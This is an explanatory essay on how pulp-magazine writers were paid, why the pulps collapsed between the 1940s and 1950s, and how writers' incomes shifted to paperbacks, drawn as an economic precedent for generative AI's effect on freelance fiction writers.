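# The collapse of the pulp magazines and what it suggests about generative AI and the income of freelance fiction writers

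## How did freelance writers make a living from the pulps?

Pulp magazines were cheap American fiction magazines named for the rough wood-pulp paper they were printed on. Newsstands sold them from 1896 to the mid-1950s, and in the 1930s more than a thousand freelance writers earned all or part of their living from the pulps, which paid by the word. That market shrank and then vanished in the 1940s and 1950s, as comics, paperbacks and television competed for its readers and magazine distribution broke down. Fiction writers now face cheap competition from generative AI, particularly large language models, which are trained on text and can write prose on request. The pulps offer a precedent of sorts, but how closely it applies depends on how money reached their writers.

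### The magazines and their readers

The New York publisher Frank Munsey made the first pulp in 1896, when he turned *The Argosy*, a struggling magazine for young people, into 192 pages of fiction for ten cents. By 1905 only one American magazine outsold it. R. D. Mullen (1995) cautions in *From Standard Magazines to Pulps and Big Slicks* that the pulps' later reputation doesn't fit these early years. They were then middle-class magazines with sedate covers. Some carried advertisements for phonographs and automobiles, and one of them published H. G. Wells. Critics began to speak of "the pulps", as an insult, only in the 1920s.

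Pulp prices stayed low. At the end of the First World War, a pulp cost between ten and twenty-five cents, according to EBSCO's *Pulp Magazines*. The publisher George Delacorte unsuccessfully tried a line of five-cent pulps. The trade paper Variety's *Literati* column (1933) reported that newsdealers put them at the back of the stand because a ten- or fifteen-cent magazine earned them two or three times as much per sale. By then, most pulps kept to one kind of story, such as westerns, detective stories or romance. In 1938, eighteen love pulps together sold about three million copies a month, according to a count cited in *Magazines in the Twentieth Century* (Peterson, 1956).

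Estimates of the number of pulps vary. Variety counted 160 in 1929 and only about 63 in January 1933, at the bottom of the Depression. Frank Gruber (1967), in *The Pulp Jungle*, his memoir of writing for the pulps, put the number at about 150 in 1934. In 1935 the publisher A. A. Wyn put it at 125, with ten million readers. Jeff Reynolds, in *The Past Is Not as Rosy as You’ve Been Led to Believe*, an article for the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, gives "as many as 250" monthly pulps by 1934. Reynolds's figure probably also comes from Gruber, who calculated that his 150 titles, several of them weeklies, added up to about 250 issues a month. The number of issues mattered more to writers than the number of titles, because each issue needed about 65,000 words.

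Glossy-paper magazines such as *The Saturday Evening Post* and *Cosmopolitan*, known as the slicks, made money differently from the pulps. A slick's publisher sold copies cheaply to gather an audience, then made his money by selling advertisers access to it. A pulp's publisher, Peterson explains, made his money from the copies themselves, and produced them so economically that he could profit if only half the print run sold. Writers' fees reflected this difference. In the early 1930s, *Cosmopolitan* paid perhaps $2,500 for an average short story, while a pulp paid around $50. Even the best-known pulp writers found it hard to move up to the slicks. Lester Dent, who wrote the monthly Doc Savage novels, tried for at least two years, and Gruber believed that Dent wrote twenty stories and sold one.

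Manuscripts were a large item in a pulp publisher's budget, even though fees were low. According to Wyn's figures, which Peterson reprints, the whole industry spent $1.5 million on manuscripts in 1935, $2 million on printing, $1.25 million on paper and $500,000 on art and engravings. Manuscripts made up 29 percent of those four costs, while a typical monthly magazine of the time spent about 8 percent of its whole budget on articles and fiction. The comparison is rough because Wyn's list leaves out salaries and distribution, but a pulp publisher clearly had more reason than most to care about what it paid per word.

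### Selling a story

Freelancers wrote their stories before looking for a buyer. Most mailed their manuscripts from around the country, with a return envelope. About 300 of the established writers lived in or near New York and took their work to editors in person. Some writers used an agent, who kept ten percent of the fee. Editors usually started with stories by writers they knew and left the "slush", the stories by strangers, to their assistants.

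Gruber describes two odd ways of choosing stories. At Standard Magazines, three readers had to approve a story unanimously. F. Orlin Tremaine, who edited *Astounding Stories*, read submissions himself, from the top of the stack down, until he had filled the issue. He then turned the stack over for the next month, so a story in the middle could sit there for more than a year.

Writers adapted to this by "slanting", or shaping each story to the habits of one magazine. In early 1935 Gruber was selling westerns to Standard, detective stories to Street & Smith and spy stories to Popular Publications. If one editor refused a story, the writer sent it to the next as if it were new. Editors could order stories by telephone from writers they trusted to deliver. Gruber's break came on a Friday in December 1934, when Popular needed 5,500 words to fill an issue going to press the next day. He had no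 plot until half past three in the morning, but he delivered the story at nine. It went to the printer without anyone telling him that Popular had bought it.

The better publishers paid on acceptance, with cheques issued on Fridays. Others paid on publication, months later, or not at all, and one editor died owing Gruber $49.50. Magazine Publishers, Wyn's company, deducted ten percent from every cheque, so its regular writers learned to mark a 5,000-word story as 5,500 words.

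The fee bought the right to print the story first in a magazine. Some publishers took all rights, while others left the author the book and film rights, which could be worth more than the original sale. One *Black Mask* writer sold a story to the movies for $500. In December 1936 several studios wanted Gruber's character the Human Encyclopedia, and he signed what he thought was a $6,000 deal with the producer David O. Selznick, but it was a thirty-day option for $200, which Selznick let lapse.

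### A penny a word

For most of the 1930s, most of the big houses paid one cent per word for accepted stories. The rate was familiar enough to be the title of an anonymous pulp writer's 1936 article in The American Mercury, *A Penny a Word*. Rates had been higher before. Peterson gives three or four cents for the 1920s, and Variety reported in 1933 that rates had just halved to one cent, which implies a previous rate of two cents.

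The publishers' accounts fit the penny rate. Harry Steeger, who ran Popular Publications, paid about $600 for all the stories in an average issue in 1939, according to the Pulp Magazines Project's *Publishers' Checks to Pulp Authors*. At a cent a word, that bought 60,000 words, or twelve stories of 5,000 words at $50 each. Cancelled cheques on the same site show that Popular paid regulars $85 to $180 per story from 1935 to 1939, which at the same rate means they were selling longer stories, of 8,500 to 18,000 words.

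Reynolds estimates that a cent in 1932 was worth 23 cents in 2024, so a $50 story paid the equivalent of about $1,150. The table applies his multiplier to the rates that Gruber remembered from 1934. The last column shows how many 5,000-word stories a single writer had to sell in a year to pay for a New York hotel room ($10.50 a week) and food ($10 a week), which together came to about $1,070 a year.

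| Buyer in 1934 | Cents per word | Pay for 5,000 words | In 2024 money | Sales needed for a year's room and food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Double Action Western* | about 1/3 | $17 | $380 | 64 |
| Martin Goodman's magazines | 1/2 | $25 | $575 | 43 |
| Standard, Popular, Street & Smith, Munsey (usual rate) | 1 | $50 | $1,150 | 22 |
| *Black Mask* (starting rate) | 2 | $100 | $2,300 | 11 |
| *Argosy*, for its star Max Brand | 5 | $250 | $5,750 | 5 |

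The income from 22 sales a year left nothing for clothes, postage or a family, and beginners had most of their work refused. A writer who placed one story in three had to write 66 to sell 22. To earn a more comfortable $3,000 a year, he had to sell 300,000 words, and Variety called it "highly improbable" that anyone had a market for his entire output.

Writers' earnings were also limited by how much the pulps could spend on stories. Gruber estimated that the magazines needed 195 million words a year, which at a cent a word came to almost $2 million. He counted 1,200 to 1,300 established writers and thought that amateurs supplied perhaps a tenth of the stories. If the established writers had split the other nine-tenths of the money equally, each would have earned about $1,400 a year, or $27 a week, roughly the pay of an assistant editor at Standard Magazines. Using Wyn's lower figure for spending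 on manuscripts, each would have earned about $1,080 a year, roughly enough for a hotel room and food.

### Gruber's two incomes

Gruber's own career shows how widely writers' earnings could vary. He lost his job editing farm papers in 1932 and decided to live by writing. A ledger he found decades later shows that from August 1932 to June 1934 he wrote 174 pieces, totaling 620,000 words, and sold 107 of them for $815. He guessed that he spent a third of the money on postage.

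Those figures mostly describe work outside the pulps, although later writers quote them as an example of pulp earnings. Only 36 of the 174 pieces were pulp stories. He sold twelve of them, for $156, and never received the money for four. The rest of the $815 came from Sunday school papers, military magazines, trade journals for door-to-door salesmen, and the *American Poultry Journal*, which paid him eight dollars for an article on worms. The ledger is therefore better evidence of how a writer fared when he could not yet get into the pulps.

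He moved to New York in July 1934 and lived for a time on free hot water and ketchup from a self-service restaurant. He earned under $400 from writing that year. Then he got the Friday telephone call, and in 1935 he wrote 57 stories, sold 55 and by his own account made about $10,000. Reynolds converts that to $229,325 in 2024 money, compared with $18,690 for the whole ledger.

Gruber's figure of $10,000 may be too high. Earning that much at a cent a word would have taken a million words, or 18,000 for each story he sold, and he was still getting a cent or less that year. SleuthSayers (2026), a crime writers' blog, notes that elsewhere in the memoir he estimated that he wrote 600,000 to 800,000 words a year from 1934 to 1941. At a cent a word, that would have earned him $6,000 to $8,000. He was writing from memory thirty years later and may have rounded up or combined two years' income. Even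 $6,000 was a very good income in 1935, several times what most pulp editors' assistants made.

Writers found it harder to raise their rate per word than to write more. In 1937 Gruber told the three publishers that bought 90 percent of his work that he now charged a cent and a half a word. All three refused, so he had to find new buyers. *Short Stories* and *Black Mask* paid him two cents.

### The few and the many

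A handful of stars earned more than Gruber. A newspaper column of the period, reprinted in Pulp Flakes' *3 Pulp Tales*, names five writers, including Max Brand, H. Bedford-Jones and Arthur J. Burks, as examples of a fast-typing elite for whom $30,000 a year or more was not unusual. That is easy to believe of Brand, the best-known pen name of Frederick Faust. By Peterson's account, he wrote about two million words a year at his peak, at four cents a word, which would come to $80,000. The claim is harder to believe of Burks. He told *The New Yorker* in 1934 that a pulp writer who made less than $400 a week wasn't worth his salt, but Gruber, who knew him well, says flatly that Burks did not make that much himself. Burks could write 200,000 words a month, but that didn't mean he could sell them all.

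The lowest earners were the thousands of unemployed people who took up writing in the Depression because there was no other work. Together they had a tenth of the market, which came to less than $200,000 a year. Even if there had been only 2,000 of them, they would have averaged under $100 each.

The number of writers who lived off magazines depends on what counts as a living. Gruber says that his 1,200 to 1,300 regulars made their livelihoods from the pulps, but admits that some of those livelihoods were meager. Peterson thinks the self-supporting freelancer was largely a myth, and cites a 1935 calculation by Jonathan Norton Leonard that all American magazines together could support about 54 professionals. Leonard assumed each writer would earn $13,000 a year, so his figure is hardly comparable with Gruber's.

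Success in the pulps did not guarantee a lasting income. Burks told the young Gruber that a pulp writer had seven years before he either moved on to better work or declined. Early in 1938 Gruber showed off a week's cheques, more than $800, to Fred MacIsaac, one of the great names of the 1920s pulps. MacIsaac said he wouldn't mind having a couple of those himself. Six weeks later he killed himself. He had not sold a story in more than six months and had saved nothing.

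### Three ways a cheap substitute cuts a writer's income

A pulp writer's income was the number of words he sold times the rate per word. A cheap substitute can reduce that income in three ways, which public discussion of AI tends to treat as one. The examples below use invented numbers and start with a writer who sells 60 stories a year at $50 each, earning $3,000.

**Reader switching** means that readers move their money or time from one kind of product to another. Suppose half the readers of our writer's magazines switch to comic books. The publishers close half the magazines, he sells 30 stories, and his income falls to $1,500. But comics publishers need scripts, and if one pays him $1,000 for them, he ends the year with $2,500.

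**Writer replacement** means that a buyer who used to pay a writer for text gets it from a machine instead. Readers still buy the same magazine in the same numbers. The editor used to spend $600 an issue on twelve stories. Now he buys three for a total of $150 and has a machine produce the other nine for a few dollars. If every editor does this, our writer sells 15 stories and earns $750, and no new product has created demand for his scripts. A mild form of this happened in the pulps without any machine. A publisher that owned a story outright could reprint it without paying for it again, and in 1933 Variety found a great many pulps doing so.

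**Dilution** means that the number of competing works grows faster than spending on them, so the average work earns less. It most hurts writers who live on a share of sales, such as novelists. Suppose readers spend $100,000 a year on 1,000 novels, an average of $100 each. Software then adds another 4,000 novels, and readers respond to the wider choice by spending $150,000. The average novel now earns $30, although no reader has given up novels and no publisher has dropped a novelist. Writers paid by the word are protected once they sell a story, because their payment doesn't depend on how many other stories are on sale. They have no such protection before the sale, when extra supply leads to more rejections or a lower rate.

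A machine-written story can harm writers in any of these ways, depending on who wanted it. A reader who stops buying novels and asks a chatbot for bedtime stories instead has switched. An editor who orders a story from the chatbot has replaced a writer. Someone who uploads a hundred such stories to an online bookshop is diluting the market for everyone else selling there.

How much the collapse of the pulps can tell us about generative AI depends largely on whether both reduce writers' income in the same way. Paperbacks, comics and television took the pulps' readers, but all three still had to buy writing from somebody, so pulp writers could at least try to sell to them instead. Generative AI can write the story itself, which leaves writers with much less paid work to move to.

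## What ended the pulp magazines?

Accounts of the pulps' end tend to list the same causes. EBSCO's *Pulp magazines in the 1950s*, a typical example, cites paper shortages and distribution trouble during the Second World War, rising costs, 25-cent paperbacks, comic books and television. All of these hurt the pulps, but they came at different times over some twenty years, and several came too early or too late to explain when readers left.

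### Street & Smith's sales

The best evidence of when readers left comes from Street & Smith, the oldest pulp publisher, which put out more than forty pulp titles. *The day the pulps died* (2008), an article in The Pulpster, a magazine for pulp collectors, gives the firm's combined monthly sales. They stayed around a million copies through the 1930s, with a peak of 1.2 million in 1935. They fell from 1940 to 1942, jumped to more than 1.6 million in 1943, and fell again from 1944. On Friday, 8 April 1949, the firm announced that it was closing its last four pulps: *The Shadow*, *Doc Savage*, *Detective Story* and *Western Story*. It also dropped its comic books. Walter Gibson, the main writer of the Shadow stories, was still turning them in steadily when his editor phoned and told him not to start the next one.

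These figures don't fit the usual story very well. Street & Smith had its best sales during the war, and the lasting decline began in 1944, when hardly anyone owned a television set.

A Kansas City Star article reprinted in the Decatur Herald (1949) describes a steeper fall. It puts the combined sales of Street & Smith's pulps and comics at over 4.25 million copies during the war and about 700,000 at the start of 1949, a loss of about five-sixths. If pulps made up about 1.6 million of the wartime total, comics made up about 2.6 million, and the firm must have lost about two million comics sales in a few years. Other publishers' comics were booming at the time, so some of Street & Smith's trouble was evidently specific to the firm.

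There are two other reasons not to treat Street & Smith as the whole industry. Its million copies a month were a small part of the market, since the eighteen love pulps alone sold about three million in 1938. It also closed magazines itself. Time magazine, reporting the 1949 closures, wrote that whenever a title lost popularity, the firm "coldly shot it down". It ended *Love Story*, once its most famous title, in February 1947, so its total circulation would have dropped that year even if every other title had kept all its readers.

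According to SF Encyclopedia's *Pulp*, some historians think that the pulps' best days ended soon after the First World War, when paper ran short and the cinema grew, and that the Depression merely delayed the end. Sales figures give this view some support. *Argosy* alone sold half a million copies a month early in the century, about half of what Street & Smith's whole list sold in the 1930s. Sales per magazine had fallen while the number of titles grew. That suited writers, who had more issues to fill, but it left each magazine with few sales to spare.

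### Paper rationing

In 1941 the government warned publishers that there would not be enough paper the next year. Time reported that early in 1943 the government ordered magazines to use 10 percent less paper than their 1942 average, with a further cut of up to 10 percent from 1 April.

Some pulps closed because of the paper shortage. *Super Science Stories* published only two issues in 1943 before the shortage forced it to close, according to SF Magazines' *Super Science Stories v04n03, February 1943*. Street & Smith's last three weeklies, *Wild West Weekly*, *Western Story* and *Love Story*, stopped appearing weekly at about the same time. Wilson (2016), in *The Pulp Calendar*, presumes that paper was the reason.

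But Street & Smith's sales that year rose a third above their 1935 peak. One explanation is that pulp publishers had always printed far more copies than they sold, so they could use less paper by printing fewer copies that would go unsold. For example, a pulp that had printed 100,000 copies and sold 55,000 would print 80,000 after a 20 percent cut, and with fewer rivals on the newsstand it might sell 75,000.

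People in the business disagreed about what the boom meant. Aron Mathieu, the editor of Writer's Digest, a trade magazine for freelancers, recalled in 1951 that some attributed it to the forced scarcity of magazines. Most of the older pulp editors thought that readers had come back for good, as they always had. Over the next five years, the editors turned out to be wrong. Rationing had hidden the pulps' weakness for a while, and readers did not leave after 1943 for lack of pulps to buy.

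Rationing made publishers consider which of their magazines earned the most from each ton of paper, and this practice may have outlasted it. Martin Goodman, who published both pulps and comics, had nearly let his pulps die by 1942 and was moving their paper to his comics, according to Timely-Atlas-Comics (2014), a blog about his company. Street & Smith was still making such choices after the war. In 1948 it closed *Pic*, a men's magazine that sold 622,000 copies a month but made no money, to free paper and press time for *Mademoiselle's Living*, a new quarterly that sold 220,000, as Time's *The Press* column reported. Publishers could drop a widely read magazine for one that advertisers preferred.

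### Comics, paperbacks and television

The table shows each rival's size before and after Street & Smith's readers left. The comics total for the 1940s is a count by the magazine Common Sense, as reported in Time. The other figures for comics and paperbacks come from Peterson, and the television figures are the usual industry estimates, rounded.

| Rival | Started | Size in the early to mid-1940s | Size after the 1949 closure |
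|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 1934, with original stories from 1937 | 25 million copies a month | up to 90 million a month in 1955 |
| 25-cent paperbacks | 1939 | 3.7 million copies in 1943 (Dell only) | over 30 million in 1950 (Dell only) |
| Television | on general sale after the war | almost no homes | 9 percent of homes in 1950, 65 percent in 1955 |

**Comics** were the first of the pulps' competitors to grow large. The earliest regular comic magazine, *Famous Funnies*, reprinted newspaper strips and lost $4,150 on its first issue in May 1934. Publishers then began to commission new stories. Superman appeared in 1938, and comics grew quickly as Street & Smith's pulps entered their 1940 to 1942 dip. Many comics readers were adults. A 1943 survey for the publisher Fawcett found that 41 percent of men aged 18 to 30 read comics, but only 16 percent of older men did. Peterson warns that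 these figures may have been promotional, since Fawcett sold advertising in its comics.

The timing suggests that comics caused a fair part of the early dip, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the later collapse. In 1943 comics and pulps were both selling well. *Common Sense* counted 25 million comics a month, along with more than nine million love and adventure pulps. Many people must have bought both, or most comics readers must have been children who had never bought pulps. Romance comics cannot have ended *Love Story* either. They were outselling even adventure comics by 1949, but the magazine had closed two years earlier.

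Comics may have hurt the pulps as much by attracting publishers as by attracting readers. In the late 1930s a comic cost three cents to produce and sold to wholesalers for six, leaving $3,000 on 100,000 copies. A pulp publisher in the same decade often cleared only $460 to $730 on an issue of that size. The comparison overstates the advantage of comics, because the $3,000 leaves out overheads and unsold copies, but the gap was wide enough for pulp publishers to notice. Louis Silberkleit, Goodman's former partner, had run a line of pulps for six years before he tried comics. He wrote in 1942 that he had made "a great deal of money" from comics in 1939 and early 1940. By 1944 Dell was earning more from comics and paperback reprints than from its screen, romance and detective magazines.

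Of the possible causes, the rise of paperbacks best matches the timing of the collapse. Pocket Books published its first 25-cent books in 1939. Bantam Books followed in 1945, and Curtis, the publisher of *The Saturday Evening Post*, distributed its books. Dell's paperback sales grew eightfold between 1943 and 1950, while Street & Smith's pulp sales fell from their peak to nothing. By 1950 Dell alone was selling about 2.5 million paperbacks a month, well above what Street & Smith's pulps had sold at their wartime peak.

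Paperbacks also offered much the same reading. A pulp buyer who liked westerns, detective stories or romances could now get a complete novel in the same shop for a quarter. Allen Grammer, Street & Smith's chairman, told The New York Times in 1949 that newsstands were selling cheap reprints of books that normally cost $1.50 to $3.50. Because so many paperbacks were reprints, readers who switched to them did not at first create much demand for new writing.

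This evidence is still circumstantial. Dell's figures cover one publisher, and paperbacks could have grown by reaching people who had never read pulps. Only a survey taken at the time could show how many pulp readers switched, and none of the people who blamed paperbacks in 1949 offered one.

**Television** came too late to start the decline. By 1948, sales at Street & Smith had been falling for four years, and fewer than one home in a hundred had a set. An April 1949 editorial in the Louisville Courier-Journal, collected in William Lampkin's *On the death of the pulps*, still described "television for all" as just around the corner. Yet The New York Times reported that month that television was the cause people mentioned most often.

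Television may have hurried some closures before it took many readers, because a publisher who expected a set in every home had little reason to keep a weak magazine going through a few bad years. It was a more direct threat to the pulps that remained in 1950. By 1955 most of them had disappeared, and the share of homes with a set had risen from about one in eleven to nearly two in three. Even then, the effect may have been gradual. Mike Ashley (2005) writes in *Transformations*, his history of the science fiction magazines, that television drew readers from magazines slowly at first and faster as the 1960s approached.

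Several newspapers also blamed radio and the movies. Both had competed with the pulps throughout the 1930s, when the pulps were selling well, so neither explains why sales fell after 1943.

### The publishers' own reasons

Street & Smith wanted to leave the pulps long before its readers did. Grammer came to the firm from Curtis in 1938 and decided that the pulps did not earn enough for the effort they took, although they were selling about a million copies a month. He later blamed radio, cheap reprints and television, but the Kansas City Star's reporter noticed that this was not his original explanation. Cheap reprints and television had not yet arrived in 1938. In 1949 the firm's president, Gerald Smith, told Time that the pulps weren't making any money and added, "We just weren't interested in them any longer."

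Street & Smith was interested in advertising. Its fashion magazine *Mademoiselle* had started awkwardly in 1935 but was selling 300,000 copies by 1940, and advertisers would pay to reach its readers, while few would pay to reach those of *Western Story*. Some competitors tried to attract more advertisers to their pulps. Standard Magazines hired research firms to find out how much its readers had to spend, then sought national advertisers.

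Other publishers turned their pulps into slicks. Fawcett's *True* sold about 240,000 copies as a pulp and barely covered its costs. In 1944 Fawcett relaunched it on glossy paper as a magazine of factual adventure for men, and by early 1947 it was selling more than a million copies an issue. *Argosy*, the first pulp, made a similar change. *True* published no fiction. Its editor, Ken Purdy, believed that men no longer read fiction in magazines and liked a good story better if they knew it had happened. A conversion like this kept the magazine's name alive but left short-story writers with one fewer magazine to sell to.

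Production costs rose 72 percent between the end of 1944 and the middle of 1947, which made the pulps harder to sustain. Publishers of slick magazines could pass the increase on to advertisers, but pulp publishers had often cleared only about half a cent a copy even in the 1930s. With margins that small, they needed many titles to make a living. Popular Publications at one time issued 42 a month, according to Illustration History's *Inside Pulp Magazines*. Having so many titles multiplied publishers' losses when costs rose.

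Publishers could not have covered the rise in printing and paper costs even if they had paid writers nothing. By a rough calculation from Wyn's 1935 figures, a 72 percent rise in those costs would have added more than $2.3 million, while all the manuscripts together cost $1.5 million. Publishers could have raised their prices, but then a pulp would have cost as much as a paperback.

People close to the business told *The New York Times* that readers had tired of the same format. Allan Echols, a pulp writer, complained in a 1951 yearbook for writers that pulp editing had hardly changed in thirty years, while the *Post* and *Vogue* had been transformed. Jack Byrne, managing editor at the pulp publisher Fiction House, replied that the editors were not at fault and blamed the publishers' problems with manufacturing, distribution and promotion.

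Both men had an interest in their answers, but the sales figures support Byrne's slightly better. If the pulps hadn't changed in thirty years, they were as stale in 1943, when they sold better than ever, as in 1948. Readers may well have tired of the magazine format, but they hadn't tired of the stories, since comics and paperbacks were full of cowboys, detectives and lovers. An old-fashioned magazine can keep its readers for years while it is the cheapest thing on the stand, but lose them quickly once something else costs as little.

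By the spring of 1949 other pulp chains were cutting back too, often by changing monthlies into bimonthlies, which halved the number of stories they bought. Dell, Fawcett, Wyn and Trojan gave up their pulps over the next few years. Popular revived *Detective Story* and *Western Story* in 1952, so at least one publisher thought Street & Smith had quit too early, but neither magazine lasted long.

### The distributors

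The last pulps needed distributors as well as readers. *Periodical Distributors, Inc. v. American News Co* (Graven, 1968), a federal judge's ruling in a later lawsuit, describes how the trade worked. Publishers gave their magazines to national distributors, which sent them to local wholesalers, which supplied more than 100,000 shops and newsstands. Most areas had only one wholesaler. The same companies handled comics and paperbacks, so the pulps competed with both for space on the same racks. Dealers earned about the same from any two magazines with the same price, so a 25-cent paperback probably earned them more than a cheaper pulp.

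The American News Company, founded in 1864, was a national distributor and a wholesaler. In 1955 it supplied about 95,000 dealers from more than 350 branches, and it sold over half of the magazines that independent national distributors handled. Its subsidiary Union News ran about 900 newsstands, many in railway stations and hotels. Publishers depended on it much as independent novelists now depend on Amazon.

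As pulp sales fell, American News and other distributors began to refuse titles that no longer made money. Their refusals hastened the end of magazines that had already lost their buyers and made it harder for weak titles to recover. The Pulpster suggests this may have been the final blow. For an individual magazine it could well have been, because a publisher without a distributor could not reach the newsstands.

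By the end of 1955 nearly all the pulps had closed or become digests, a smaller format. *Astounding*, Street & Smith's science fiction magazine, had switched to the digest format in November 1943 and outlasted the firm's other fiction magazines. According to Ashley, only one of the fourteen American science fiction magazines was still a pulp at the start of 1956.

By then American News was itself in trouble. On 17 July 1952 the Justice Department sued it and Union News for monopolizing magazine distribution. The government alleged that Union News sold magazines from other distributors only if American News, its parent company, agreed, and that it gave the best display to magazines under exclusive contract. The companies settled on 1 September 1955, without a trial and without admitting anything. The federal court's judgment in New York, *United States v. The American News Company* (1955),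 required Union News to choose its magazines in its own interest and barred American News from promising publishers special treatment at Union News.

Meanwhile American News was losing customers. Street & Smith had moved to a rival distributor, S-M News, in 1949, and Time Inc. followed in 1955. American News's net income fell from about $4.5 million in 1948 to $817,000 in 1953 and $434,000 in 1954. In June 1955 Henry Garfinkle, who had built up a chain of newsstands, became president after he and some 200 associates quietly bought up the company's shares. He dropped its demand for exclusive national rights, but publishers kept leaving. *Collier's* and *Woman's Home Companion*, two of the biggest magazines it distributed, closed in January 1957, and in April Dell announced that it would find another distributor. American News stopped distributing magazines around 24 June 1957 and laid off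 about 8,000 people.

Accounts differ on why the company stopped. According to Graven, it lost one distribution contract after another, and by 1957 its losses on periodicals had passed $8 million. Histories of science fiction and comic books have repeated another account, that investors realized the company's property was worth more than its business, took control and sold it off. One version of this account adds that a court had found the company guilty and ordered it to sell its newsstands.

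That last detail is wrong. The 1955 settlement included no finding of guilt and no order to sell, and Union News still had about 700 newsstands when Graven ruled in 1968. American News also carried on with its other businesses. The rest of the second account is harder to dismiss, because Garfinkle's group did take control and the company did sell its distribution equipment. But profits had fallen by 90% before he arrived. The most likely explanation combines the two accounts. Distribution was losing money, and owners with no attachment to it saw that they would do better without it.

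Fiction magazine publishers had to turn to the remaining distributors, who could choose their customers and often insisted on larger pages and monthly issues. Small bimonthly digests with few advertisements could seldom afford either. Many closed, and science fiction writers lost a good part of their short-story market. Most of the pulps had already gone. *Science Fiction Quarterly*, the last science fiction pulp, ended in February 1958, while *Ranch Romances* continued until 1971.

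### Which causes mattered most

Paperbacks and comics probably did the pulps the most harm. Both offered similar stories at similar prices in the same shops, and both were growing fast in the years when the pulps declined. Paperbacks deserve the larger share of the blame for the decline after 1943, although the evidence for this is mainly that the dates match.

The second cause, almost as important as paperbacks, was the publishers' finances. Rising costs wiped out the pulps' very thin profits while slicks and comics offered a better return on the same paper. Finances may well have been the main cause, since Street & Smith planned to stop publishing pulps while they were still selling well, and some of its lost sales came from magazines it had closed itself. Sales figures for individual pulps from several publishers between 1944 and 1949 could show which cause mattered more. If the titles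 that stayed open kept their readers, the publishers did more than paperbacks to end the pulps.

Television ranks third among the causes. It helped end the pulps that remained in the 1950s and made a recovery like the one in 1943 very unlikely, but it almost certainly did not start the decline. The distributors' refusals rank below television because they mostly hit magazines that were already failing. Stale editing may have made every other problem worse, but there is no good way to measure its effect.

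Wartime rationing was among the least important causes, though many accounts begin with it. It closed some titles but helped the survivors. The failure of American News in June 1957 mattered least, because nearly all the pulps had already gone.

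## What happened to the pulp writers' incomes?

No survey followed the pulp writers from the 1930s into the 1950s, so nobody knows how many kept writing or what they earned. The evidence consists of memoirs, a few sales notebooks and cheques, and interviews that fans recorded decades later. Most of it comes from writers who found other work in publishing or film, and those who took office jobs seldom left an account.

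Even the lists of writers who moved successfully can mislead. The Pulpster names six people who shifted to new markets as pulp work declined: Richard Sale, Edmond Hamilton, Julius Schwartz, Frank Gruber, Steve Fisher and Gardner Fox. But at least four had other work before the lasting decline began in 1944. Fisher went to Hollywood in 1941 and Gruber in 1942. Hamilton was writing comics by 1942, according to Thomas's *Edmond Hamilton Comics 1940s*. Fox had started in comics before Superman appeared in 1938, according to University of Oregon Libraries' *Pulp Time Machines*. These men left, or had a second income, while they could still sell to the pulps, so we can learn little from their success about the writers who still depended on the magazines in 1949.

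### Paperbacks

Paperback publishers paid authors very little at first. Gruber recalled that in 1939 Pocket Books paid one cent a copy and the hardback publisher took half, so the author got $250 on a printing of 50,000 copies. Advances rose after the war, when publishers could buy paper freely again. Bantam advanced $4,000 for Gruber's mystery *The Gift Horse* and sold 341,000 copies. But these books were reprints, and a writer who had published only in magazines usually had no hardback to reprint.

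Fawcett opened the market to new novels when it launched Gold Medal Books at the end of 1949. At the time, it was distributing another publisher's reprints under a contract that barred it from publishing its own reprints for ten years. It got around the contract by publishing paperback originals, as Black explains in *The Post-War Years and the Evolution of the PBO*, a history for collectors.

An author who went straight to paperback did not have to share the royalty with a hardback publisher. If a paperback publisher printed 200,000 copies and paid a cent on each, the author of a reprint would get $1,000 and his hardback publisher would get $1,000, while the author of an original would get all $2,000. Robert Wade and Bill Miller, who wrote thrillers together as Wade Miller, realized this and moved to Gold Medal. Some hardback publishers fought back. The agent Donald MacCampbell said one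 of them threatened to boycott his agency if it kept dealing with publishers of originals, according to Art and Popular Culture's *Gold Medal Books*.

The table compares what a novel of about 60,000 words earned in different markets. The 1941 figure is the total Gruber expected to earn from one mystery. The two Fawcett-era figures for Harry Whittington, a Florida crime novelist, come from *Harry Whittington* (Haut, 2017). Ballantine's advance comes from *The Fifties*, an essay by the science fiction writer Barry Malzberg. The last column gives rounded figures adjusted for consumer prices.

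| Sale | Pay | In 1935 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Pulp at a cent a word, 1935 | $600 | $600 |
| Gruber's mysteries, all sales together, 1941 | $2,900 to $3,500 | $2,700 to $3,300 |
| Pulp at a cent a word, 1952 | $600 | $310 |
| Fawcett's advance to Whittington, 1952 | $1,000 | $520 |
| Ballantine's opening advances, 1953 | $5,000 | $2,570 |
| Whittington's monthly novels, from 1964 | $1,000 | $440 |

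In 1952 Fawcett's advance was two-thirds more than a penny-a-word pulp would have paid for the same novel. But prices had almost doubled since 1935, so the advance bought slightly less than $600 had then. Fawcett paid by the number of copies it printed, so a popular book could earn much more than its advance. Fawcett also let authors keep the film, television and foreign rights, a decision Whittington thought was "insane".

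Even novelists lost income when the pulps closed, as Gruber's 1941 total shows. A pulp paid him $1,000 to $1,500 to run a mystery as a serial, more than he got from any other buyer. He then sold the same book to a hardback publisher, a book club, a cheap hardback line and a paperback house. A writer who sold a paperback original usually gave up most of those other sales.

Whittington's career shows how much difference the paperback market could make to one writer. He took seven years to sell his first story, for $15 in 1943, and another five to sell regularly. In 1949 an editor at a writers' conference told him that publishers wanted crime stories. By his own account, he plotted one on the bus home, wrote it on Monday night and had a $250 cheque from the newspaper syndicate King Features by Friday. He went on to publish about 180 novels under more than twenty names. Gold Medal was his best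 market. In an article that Crider quotes in *Harry Whittington Says* (2006), he warned that writers who merely imitated its books might end up at publishers "several pay grades lower".

He ended up there himself, delivering a novel a month for 39 months from 1964 at $1,000 each. The $12,000 a year was a comfortable income, but he had to write 720,000 words a year to earn it. Adjusted for inflation, he was making about three-quarters of the penny a word paid in the 1930s. He also wrote novels based on the television series *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* for a flat fee, which Haut puts at $1,500 and Gorman (2010), in *Harry Whittington*, at $1,000. Then his agent told him that he was no longer marketable, and he took a job at the Department of Agriculture.

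The crime writer Ed Gorman interviewed Whittington three times and never understood why he gave up so easily. One reason, according to a reader of Gorman's blog who cited Whittington's own account, was that he had put his money into a horror film that no distributor would take. Whittington was also exhausted. After about eight years in the job, he found another agent and returned with a long run of historical novels, so the first agent had probably been wrong about him.

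Other novelists were doing very well from paperbacks in the same years. *Publishing*, a 1960s Time article, reported that even a modest seller could often earn its author $20,000 in paperback. That figure was for books first published in hardback, and few writers of monthly paperback originals could hope to earn that much.

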